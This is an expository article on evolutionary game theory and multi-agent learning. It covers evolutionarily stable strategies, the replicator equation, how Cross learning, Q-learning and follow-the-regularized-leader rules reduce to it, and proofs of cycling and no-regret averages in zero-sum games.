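# Evolutionary dynamics of multi-agent learning and the evolution of learning agents' preferences

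## Games, learning and selection

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the theory to the biologist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why so many species have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female, and when males outnumber females the advantage reverses, so the ratio moves back towards equality. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the theory's central concept in 1973. Economists and philosophers then applied the theory to the spread of customs and beliefs, and computer scientists applied it to programs that learn.

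A program that learns by trial and error in a fixed environment can settle on whatever works best there. Once a second learner enters the environment, the best action for each depends on what the other has learned so far, which keeps changing. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, calls this the "moving target function problem". The target moves because the other agents are learning, so someone who knows their learning rules (the procedures by which they change their behaviour after experience) may be able to describe the motion mathematically.

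### Two games and their equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey of the field, use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

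| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are material payoffs, which are what a player actually gains from an outcome. Biologists call this fitness. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

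Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin. The first player gets 1 if the sides match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Whatever the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. It is pure if it always gives the same action and mixed if it chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Matching pennies has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. If the second player shows heads with probability y, the first player earns y on average from heads and 1 − y from tails, so the two are equally good only when y is one half. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so in equilibrium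 both players show heads with probability one half.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Many games have several, and the definition gives no way to choose among them and does not describe how players would reach one. The usual justification assumes that players know all the payoffs, know that everyone else knows them, and can derive the equilibrium themselves. Vidal points out that this equilibrium concept was never meant to explain how learning machines behave.

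### Evolutionary stability

A further difficulty is that a Nash equilibrium does not protect a population from drift, which is change that comes from chance rather than from any advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game in which two players get 2 each if both use strategy S₁, and 1 each otherwise. A population in which everyone uses S₂ is at a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. But since switching does not lower a player's payoff, a second player may also switch by chance. When the two meet, they earn 2 each, and S₁ begins to spread.

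Maynard Smith's remedy was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that a small group using any other strategy cannot displace. Write π(a, b) for the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. Then σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things is true:

- π(σ, σ) > π(μ, σ), so the newcomer does worse against the established population than its members do against each other; or
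- π(σ, σ) = π(μ, σ) and π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ), so the newcomer does equally well against the established population but worse when it meets its own kind.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not ESSs. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, since a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors get 1. The second condition matters for mixed strategies. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth V, and an animal injured in a fight loses C, which is more than V. Every alternative does as well against fighting with probability V/C as that strategy does against itself, but the strategy is evolutionarily stable because it does better against each alternative than that alternative does against itself. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

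When the two players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, the natural model has a separate population for each role, and stability is harder to achieve. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) cites the result that a pair of strategies is then evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who changes strategy alone does worse. In matching pennies, a pair of players who both toss fair coins fails this test, because either could switch to always showing heads and do no worse.

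### Repeated games

Players can reward or punish each other in a repeated game, but not in a game they play only once. A strategy for a repeated game is a rule for responding to everything that has happened so far. These rules can be arbitrarily complex, so researchers often study only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated (CC), I cooperated and the other defected (CD), the reverse (DC), and both defected (DD). McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, consider memory-one strategies a reasonable approximation to how people play in economic experiments.

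Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. As a memory-one strategy, it has an opening cooperation probability of 1, followed by (1, 0, 1, 0). With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each in every round, while a tit-for-tat player who meets an unconditional defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The strategy is famous for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but it copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives their long-run cooperation rate as only one half when mistakes are rare. All four outcomes are then equally common, and the average payoff in the example game falls from 3 to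 2.25.

Which strategies spread therefore depends on what happens within each repeated game, and also a good deal on which strategies the modeller includes. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) modelled a population of 100 whose members could use only four simple strategies, among them tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors had a 1.3 per cent chance of eventually taking over, against 1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. Unconditional cooperators could then displace tit-for-tat, because they do not keep retaliating after a mistake, and defectors could displace the cooperators. The population spent 61.9 per cent of its time in universal defection. When Baek and colleagues included all sixteen memory-one strategies that never randomise, and kept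 the cost of cooperating low, the most common strategy was instead win-stay, lose-shift, written (1, 0, 0, 1), which repeats an action that has just earned a high payoff and otherwise changes it. Its share was 26.0 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for unconditional defection.

### The replicator equation

The definition of an ESS describes a resting place and leaves out the journey. For the journey the standard tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let xᵢ be the share of a large population that uses action i, let x be the list of all the shares, and let A be the table of payoffs. If individuals meet at random, action i earns (Ax)ᵢ on average and the population as a whole earns xᵀAx. The equation is

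dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

An action's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the average payoff. If the payoff is below average, the share shrinks.

Take the prisoner's dilemma and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Putting these into the equation gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

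which is negative whenever both kinds are present. If half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, and cooperation shrinks towards zero without ever quite getting there. At x = 1, though, the right-hand side is zero, and a population of pure cooperators stays as it is for ever, because the equation cannot bring in an action that nobody uses. Random meeting is a substantial assumption too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which individuals play only against their neighbours on a grid, and there, for some payoffs, cooperators survive alongside defectors.

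For two players in different roles there are two populations, with shares x and y and payoff tables A and B, and each population's success depends on the state of the other:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ ((Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ ((xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy)

The equations have the same interpretation as before, except that an action now earns its payoff against the other population and competes for share only with actions in its own. In matching pennies, if x and y are the first and second players' probabilities of playing heads, the equations reduce to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x). The first player moves towards heads when the second plays mostly heads, and the second moves away from whichever side the first favours. The probabilities stay constant if both are one half, but from other mixed starting points they circle that point and never reach it.

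These equations have two interpretations, and most of the theory of multi-agent learning depends on moving between them. In the biological interpretation, xᵢ is the fraction of individuals who use action i, and no individual needs to randomise. In the other, each role has a single agent, and xᵢ is the probability that the agent picks action i. Bloembergen and colleagues match a population to a player, a type of individual to an action, and fitness to reward. An action that has died out in the population corresponds to one that the agent has stopped trying and so can learn nothing more about.

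Vidal objects to this translation because agents do not literally replicate. They might all copy whatever did best in the last round, and results about replication would not carry over directly. The objection is sound, but processes other than reproduction can also lead to the replicator equation. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that it follows if each individual compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Wang, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems*, distinguish such imitation from learning from one's own feedback, as artificial agents usually do. The replicator equation has also been proved to describe some agents that learn from their own feedback, when their learning steps are very small.

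### Three levels of change

An agent's strategy is only one of the things about it that can change. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, the learner tries a slightly altered version of its current strategy and keeps the new version if it scores better on an objective, the quantity that the learner tries to increase. The learning rule and the objective stay fixed.

Selection can also change which learning rules or objectives are common. McAvoy and colleagues model this as a slower process. Individuals adjust their strategies under one rule for a while, then may switch to another depending on the payoffs each rule has produced. This comparison uses the learner's own material payoff, whatever the learner was trying to increase, even if that included its partner's payoff.

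Finally, developers and users replace whole models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens the training of a single AI system to the development of one organism. It likens the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which systems to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. This analogy is looser than the others. A company may drop a model because of its price or speed, and the replicator equation applies only if a model's adoption rises with its advantage over the average on some measurable payoff.

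### Three meanings of "preference"

The literature uses the word "preference" for three different things, and an argument that slides between them can go badly wrong.

In game theory, a preference is a player's fixed ranking of the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player ranks exploiting the other first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third and being exploited last. A ranking has no magnitudes, so raising the payoff for exploiting from 5 to 50 would change neither the ranking nor the equilibrium, although it would change the speed of the replicator dynamics.

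A learner's preference is the objective it pursues. McAvoy and colleagues compare selfish learners, which pursue their own payoff, with learners that sometimes try to increase the sum of both players' payoffs and sometimes try to reduce the gap between them. For single outcomes of the example game, exploitation is worth 5 and mutual cooperation 3 when measured by the learner's own payoff, but 5 and 6 when measured by the sum. A learner that pursues the sum therefore favours mutual cooperation, even though its own payoff is lower there.

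A trained model's preference is a measured tendency to choose one option over another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offered twenty language models from ten providers pairs of tasks, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same task, and required each model to carry out the one it chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and over occupational tasks. Requiring them to do the work matters because measured preferences can depend on how they are elicited. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that orders sixteen values by asking a model which of two is more important, then orders them again based on the actions the model chooses in 3,000 dilemmas, so that researchers can measure the distance between the two orderings.

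A disposition also need not amount to a single ranking. Language models' choices between pairs of options are often inconsistent, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that these choices may come from several coherent orderings. Suppose a model follows the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will then choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can explain.

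### Kinds of evidence

Claims about learning and selection in games rest on proofs, simulations, controlled experiments and field observation. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, but one that assumes tiny learning steps does not cover learners that take large ones. Simulations can handle games and learning rules that are too complicated for proof, but their results apply only to the settings that someone ran, and Baek and colleagues' populations show how much a change in the list of strategies can matter. Controlled experiments with people or actual language models let researchers vary one condition and attribute the difference to it, though the tasks are usually artificial. Field observation deals with deployed systems that have real money or real users at stake, but prices, rules and models tend to change together, so it is often hard to tell which of them caused an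 effect.

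## How a learning rule becomes an evolutionary equation

In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) were the first to prove that the replicator equation describes agents that learn from their own rewards in very small steps. Their learning rule is a version of one that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described in the 1950s. Multi-agent learning researchers usually call the rule Cross learning, after the economist John Cross, who published it in 1973.

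### Cross learning

A Cross learner stores a probability for each action and nothing else. It draws an action at random according to these probabilities, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and shifts its probabilities towards the action it has just taken. As Bloembergen and colleagues give the rule, the probability xᵢ of action i changes

- to xᵢ + r(1 − xᵢ) if i is the action just taken, and
- to xᵢ − r xᵢ if the learner took some other action.

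A reward of 0 leaves the learner's action probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 1 makes it certain to repeat the action it just took. A reward never lowers the probability of the action that earned it, so a poor action becomes less likely only because better actions gain more when they are chosen. The learner does not need to know the payoffs, or even that there is another player.

Rewards above 1 could push a probability below zero, so the prisoner's dilemma payoffs have to be divided by 5 before a Cross learner can use them. Mutual cooperation is then worth 0.6, exploiting the other player 1, mutual defection 0.2 and being exploited 0. Suppose that both players cooperate half the time. Four things can happen in the next round, each with a chance of one quarter:

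| Learner | Other player | Reward | Learner's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average of the last column is 0.425, so the expected change is −0.075.

The same calculation works for any game. Let uᵢ be the average reward of action i against the other player's current strategy. With probability xᵢ the learner takes action i, and xᵢ then rises by uᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes another action j, and xᵢ falls by uⱼxᵢ on average. Adding these up gives

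expected change in xᵢ = xᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ)

The sum in the bracket is the learner's average reward, so the whole expression is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In the example, cooperation earns 0.3, defection 0.6 and the mixture 0.45, which gives 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075 again.

### The limit of small steps

The formula gives the exact expected change, −0.075, but no learner in the table changes by that amount. One jumps to a cooperation probability of 0.8, and another stops cooperating permanently. A learner's actual path stays close to the average path if every change is multiplied by a small step size α. If α is 0.001, the four outcomes change the probability of cooperating by +0.0003, 0, −0.0005 and −0.0001. Over a thousand rounds, the expected changes add up to about −0.07, while the random variation mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.009. If α is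 0.1, ten rounds produce roughly the same expected change, but the standard deviation is 0.09, which is larger than the expected change.

As α shrinks towards zero, and time is counted in units of 1/α rounds, the noise disappears. The other player learns in the same way, so uᵢ changes with that player's strategy y. If A is the first learner's payoff table, uᵢ is (Ay)ᵢ, and the limit is the two-population replicator equation from the previous section. The two-population version applies even in a symmetric game, because each learner has its own list of probabilities.

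In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, two learners who each start with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating fall to 10 per cent at about t = 8.7, or after some 8,700 rounds with a step size of 0.001. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners with this step size in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and the stag hunt (a coordination game). The simulated paths lay on the equations' curves.

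Other learning rules have different limiting equations. In a game with two actions, a learner that follows the gradient of its expected payoff changes x, the probability of one action, in proportion to the payoff difference, without the factor x(1 − x). A rare action can then recover as fast as a common one, which cannot happen under the replicator equation.

### Q-learning and the effect of exploration

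Q-learning is a more widely used rule. The learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what each action earns and, in a game that is the same every round, corrects the estimate after taking the action:

Qᵢ becomes Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ)

The learner must also decide how often to try actions that look inferior. With softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration, it takes action i with a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the actions, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

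Softmax choice makes the logarithm of the ratio xᵢ/xₖ equal to (Qᵢ − Qₖ)/τ. If each estimate moves towards its action's average reward at the same rate α, then

d/dt log(xᵢ/xₖ) = (α/τ)(uᵢ − uₖ) − α log(xᵢ/xₖ)

The first part favours whichever action earns more. The second pulls the ratio back towards one, and pulls harder the further the ratio has strayed. Written for a single action, this is the selection-mutation equation, which Bloembergen and colleagues credit to work by Tuyls and others in 2003:

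dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ) [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy] − αxᵢ [log xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ log xₖ]

The selection term is the replicator equation, running faster at lower temperatures. The mutation term moves probability from common actions to rare ones. An action's growth rate from this term rises without limit as the action becomes rarer, so no action ever dies out. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) derived an equation of the same form from learners that add up their rewards but gradually forget old ones. In their version, the mutation term is proportional to the rate of forgetting and vanishes if memory is perfect.

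The mutation term also moves the place where learning comes to rest. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, cooperation earns 1 + y less than defection when the other player cooperates with probability y. Two identical learners are therefore at rest when

log(x/(1 − x)) = −(1 + x)/τ

At a temperature of 1 the solution is x = 0.227. Both learners settle at about 23 per cent cooperation, although defection is better whatever the other does. Each earns about 1.63 per round, compared with 1 under mutual defection, and either could raise its own average to 1.91 by always defecting. The resting point is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. It is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

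The size of the bias depends on the temperature relative to the payoffs. At a temperature of 0.5 the learners cooperate 10 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 only 0.6 per cent. If the temperature stays at 1 and the payoffs are divided by 5, they cooperate 43 per cent of the time, although the rescaling does not change the ranking of outcomes or the Nash equilibrium. These learners cooperate even though their objective includes only their own reward, so some cooperation among learners of this kind is not evidence of a cooperative objective.

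Exploration leaves the resting point unchanged in some games. In matching pennies, for example, the equilibrium is an even mixture, where the mutation term is zero at every temperature. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that when agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as bids in an auction, the resting probability of an action is also proportional to the exponential of its average reward divided by the temperature. The resting point therefore generally differs from a Nash equilibrium.

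### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

The derivation assumed that all the estimates move at the same rate, but they do not in ordinary Q-learning. The learner updates only the estimate for the action it took, so Qᵢ moves at an average rate of αxᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ). A learner that cooperates 10 per cent of the time updates its estimate for defection nine times as often as its estimate for cooperation. If a few bad rounds make cooperation look worse than it is, the learner cooperates less and so takes longer to correct the estimate.

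Ordinary Q-learning still has the same resting points, because its average updates stop only when every estimate equals the reward it estimates. But it takes a different path, which can lead to a different equilibrium in a game that has several.

Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Kaisers and Tuyls introduced in 2010, divides the step by the probability of the action:

Qᵢ becomes Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ)(r − Qᵢ)

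An action that the learner takes a tenth as often as another now gets corrections ten times as large, so all the estimates move at the same average rate and the selection-mutation equation is the correct small-step limit. This adjustment adds noise, since the estimate for a rare action depends on a few large corrections. Once xᵢ falls below α, a single correction moves the estimate past the reward.

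Researchers have also used the equation to work out the effects of changing the learning rule. One such change is leniency, where a learner collects several rewards for an action and updates its estimate with only the best of them. In the stag hunt as Bloembergen and colleagues define it, hunting stag earns 4 if the other player does the same and 1 if not, while hunting hare always earns 3. Against someone who hunts stag half the time, stag earns 2.5 on average, less than hare, but a learner that keeps the better of two rewards values stag at 3.25. The equation keeps its form, with these inflated values in place of the average payoffs. The learner's material payoffs are unchanged, but because it acts on the inflated values, selection favours stag whenever the other player hunts it more than 42 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent without leniency.

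### Exponential weights and follow-the-regularized-leader

Suppose a softmax learner gives old payoffs as much weight as new ones. It replaces the estimate Qᵢ with yᵢ, the total payoff that action i would have earned so far, and chooses i with probability proportional to exp(yᵢ). This is the exponential-weights algorithm. Unlike Cross learning, this form of the algorithm requires the payoff of every action in every round, including actions the learner did not take.

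Over a short interval δ each total grows by δuᵢ, so the ratio xᵢ/xₖ is multiplied by exp(δ(uᵢ − uₖ)). As δ shrinks, this becomes

d/dt log(xᵢ/xₖ) = uᵢ − uₖ

which is the replicator equation written in ratios, with no mutation term. In the prisoner's dilemma the Q-learner's two estimates end up between 1 and 2 apart, so at a temperature of 1 it always goes on cooperating at least 12 per cent of the time. The totals of an exponential-weights learner drift apart for ever, and its cooperation dwindles to nothing.

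Exponential weights belongs to a larger family called follow-the-regularized-leader, or FTRL. These learning rules favour actions with high cumulative payoff while a penalty term smooths the choice. The "leader" is the action with the highest total so far. A learner that simply followed it would jump from one action to another whenever the lead changed, so an FTRL learner chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

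Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x)

where the penalty h is larger for strategies that concentrate on few actions. If h(x) is Σᵢ xᵢ log xᵢ, the solution is exponential weights. Other penalties give other equations. With half the sum of the squared probabilities, for instance, a learner can drop a poor action completely and take it up again later, which the replicator equation rules out.

### Large steps, long horizons and noise

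Learners with the same small-step limit can behave very differently when their steps are large. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three processes that all lead to the replicator equation: reproduction in separate generations, imitation of more successful individuals, and exponential weights. The comparison uses two-option congestion games, in which an option's payoff falls as more of the population uses it. The replicator equation always converges to equilibrium in these games.

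With a large step, exponential weights can fail to converge in a simple game. Suppose each of two roads gives a payoff of 1 minus the share of drivers using it, so the equilibrium is an even split. Under exponential weights with step δ, a small deviation from that split is multiplied by 1 − δ/2 at each update. With δ = 1, the deviation halves each time. With δ = 5, it is multiplied by −1.5, so the drivers overshoot by more at each update until the share on the first road alternates between about 86 and 14 per cent. If the shares changed through reproduction instead, with the same step of 5, a small deviation would shrink to two-sevenths of its size in each generation.

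Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that reproduction converges in their games for every step size. Whether imitation converges depends on the position of the equilibrium. Under exponential weights, every equilibrium becomes unstable once the steps are large enough, and the behaviour eventually becomes chaotic except in a balanced case like the two roads. The terms that distinguish the processes are proportional to the square of the step, so they drop out of the limit. A result about the replicator equation therefore carries over to a learning algorithm only if its steps are small enough, and how small depends on the algorithm and the game.

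Even with small steps, a learner and the equation can end up in different places. As Garrido-Merchán states it, the Börgers-Sarin theorem guarantees only that the learner's path converges to the equation's solution over any fixed, finite stretch of time. In the earlier example of two Cross learners who start at one half and take full-sized steps, each round of mutual cooperation cuts their probability of defecting by 60 per cent. That is fast enough for about 12 per cent of such pairs to cooperate in every round for ever. Under the equation, every such pair ends in mutual defection. With a step size of 0.1, the chance of unbroken cooperation is about three in a billion, but it stays above zero for any positive step size. Ianni (2011) raises the general objection that Cross learners may never learn an equilibrium action, even when every alternative is certain to earn less.

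For softmax learners, noise also has a larger effect at lower temperatures. An error of 0.1 in an estimate changes the odds between two actions by about 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, but nearly triples them at a temperature of 0.1. Galstyan found in simulations that lower temperatures required smaller learning rates for the agents' behaviour to match the equation's predictions.

### Many agents and several states

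With thousands of learners, an equation for each one is hard to solve, and a single equation for their average strategy can be wrong. For example, a large population of Cross learners who each cooperate half the time has the same average strategy as one in which half always cooperate and half always defect. In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, the first population moves away from cooperation at a rate of 0.075, but the second never changes because none of its members ever tries the other action.

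Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, derived a partial differential equation that tracks the whole distribution of strategies. It describes how the density of learners at each strategy changes as they learn, assuming that all use the same learning rule and that each learner's reward depends on the population as a whole. The derivation assumes infinitely many agents, but the equation described a population of 1,000 well in their experiments.

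Real agents often interact with only a few neighbours, and their actions may change the situation they face next. *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) extends the equations to Q-learners on a network, where each pair of neighbours plays a game with several states. The players' actions determine the chances of moving between states, and each agent's estimates include discounted future rewards. One set of equations describes how the games move between states, and another describes how the estimates change, with separate terms for their average drift and their random spread.

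To keep the calculation finite, the derivation assumes that once a neighbour's state is known, the agent's own state gives no further information about the neighbour's other neighbours. A second simplification requires a small learning rate α. The states change at a rate that does not depend on α, whereas the drift of the estimates is proportional to α and their random spread to α². When α is small, the states therefore settle into stable frequencies before the agents' strategies change much, so the equations can treat those frequencies as given.

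They tested this on 100 agents on a grid, playing a prisoner's dilemma with a rich state and a poor one. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 5 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one. Mutual cooperation led to the rich state with probability 0.8, and any other outcome led there with probability 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.8, the states reached their predicted frequencies within one time step, and the average strategy closely followed the predicted curve to full cooperation in both states.

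Future rewards explain this result. Between two cooperators, cooperating raises the chance of the rich state by 0.5, and mutual cooperation yields 3.8 more there. After discounting, cooperating is therefore worth about 1.5 in the next round alone, three times its cost. When Geng and colleagues set the benefit to 1.2 in both states, cooperation did not emerge. The agents sought their own reward throughout, and a one-round payoff table would have predicted the wrong outcome. The method works for a narrow range of learning rates, since the separation between fast states and slow learning held well only below about 0.001.

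### Neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so several of the derivation's assumptions no longer hold. Training the network on one action can change its estimates for others, because the estimates share weights. Many of these learners also train on stored data from earlier rounds, so they respond partly to how the other player used to behave.

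Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the replicator equation's curves with the paths of three kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, the stag hunt and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players. Tabular Q-learners came close to the curves when their learning rates were small enough, and so did policy-gradient learners, which adjust their action probabilities directly. Deep Q-networks with softmax exploration departed from the curves. In matching pennies, their cycles grew wider instead of following the replicator equation's closed loops, and in Chicken they drifted towards defection.

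The equation still predicted fairly well where the deep learners spent their time. In the prisoner's dilemma, most runs ended near mutual defection, although some starting points led elsewhere. When the networks explored by taking their best action except for an occasional random one, the game had two resting points instead of one. The deep learners differed from the tabular ones in several ways at once, including the network itself, the noise in its training and the use of a delayed copy of the network to set its targets, so it is hard to say which difference caused the departures from the equation. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore estimate stability from recorded training runs, a method that can handle the full algorithm but gives no guarantee about other runs.

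## Proofs about convergence and cycling

In matching pennies, players who follow the replicator equation circle the equilibrium and never reach it. To prove this, let x and y again be their probabilities of showing heads, and consider the product

H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

Since dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x), the logarithm of H changes at the rate

(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x)

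where one term comes from each player's learning. The terms always cancel, so H stays constant.

H equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere cannot reach the equilibrium. If both start with mixed strategies, they stay on a closed loop along which H keeps its starting value. Suppose the first player shows heads 80 per cent of the time (x = 0.8) and the second 50 per cent (y = 0.5), so that H is 0.04. The second player does better with tails, so y falls, and once it is below 0.5 the first player moves towards tails too. By the time x has fallen to 0.5, y must be 0.2 to keep H at 0.04. The pair then passes through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and returns to its starting point. A small loop takes 4π units of time, or about 12,600 rounds for Cross learners with a step size of 0.001.

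### Recurrence in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes matching pennies zero-sum and leaves the replicator equation unchanged. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that FTRL learners in continuous time never settle in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play is recurrent, meaning that it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it started. With more than two actions, the path need not be a closed loop. The players may use different penalty terms, and the result extends to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

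The proof tracks the differences between the actions' cumulative payoffs, since these determine an FTRL learner's strategy. The payoffs to a player's actions depend on the other player's strategy, not on the player's own. As a result, in every game, if each point in a small region of payoff differences moves according to the learning rule, the region may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same.

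A zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium x* also has a conserved quantity that keeps the payoff differences bounded. For exponential weights, it is the sum of −x*ᵢ log xᵢ over both players' actions, which equals −½ log H in matching pennies. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that, for almost every starting point, bounded motion that preserves volume returns close to where it started, because a region of fixed volume cannot keep moving within a bounded space without overlapping where it has already been.

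If no equilibrium uses every action, the corresponding quantity falls for a while. The players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play can converge to a point only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium.

With steps of finite size, the loops turn into outward spirals. Suppose both players use exponential weights with step δ and learn from average payoffs. The loops are convex curves when plotted in terms of payoff differences. Each update moves along a tangent to the current loop, so it ends outside the loop and H falls. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + δ²/4). Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. The distance grows by about 17 per cent per loop of 126 rounds with δ = 0.1, and by 1.6 per cent per loop of about 1,260 rounds with δ = 0.01.

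### Averages and regret

In matching pennies, the players' average strategies converge to the equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of showing heads. Under the replicator equation, log(x/(1 − x)) grows at the rate 2y − 1. This logarithm returns to its starting value after each full loop, so 2y − 1 averages zero over the loop and y averages one half. The same argument shows that x averages one half, although x and y never both equal one half at the same moment.

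A more general result about averages concerns a learner's regret, which is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's actual average payoff. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that, whatever the other players do, an FTRL learner's regret after time t is at most (max h − min h)/t, where h is its penalty term. For exponential weights with two actions, the bound is (log 2)/t, so by time 100 the learner has earned at most 0.007 less per unit of time than the best single action would have. In discrete time, the worst-case bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, and the learner has to reduce its step size over time. A learner is said to have no regret if its regret is zero or less in the long run.

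When every player has no regret, the frequencies of the joint outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one action while the others played as before. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the definition also allows players' choices to be correlated, which permits some odd behaviour.

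Suppose two friends each pick one of two cafés and earn 1 each if they meet. Before leaving home, each may throw away 0.1. If both always throw the money away and always meet, half the time at each café, they earn 0.9 each. A friend who committed to one café and kept the money would meet the other only half the time and earn 0.5, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet throwing the money away is a strictly dominated action, because keeping it is better by 0.1 whatever the other friend does, and no Nash equilibrium includes such an action. FTRL learners would stop throwing the money away because the total payoff for keeping it grows by 0.1 more every round, but the no-regret guarantee alone would not ensure this.

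In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, because each player's own action frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium together form a Nash equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may keep cycling, as they do in a game devised by Lloyd Shapley.

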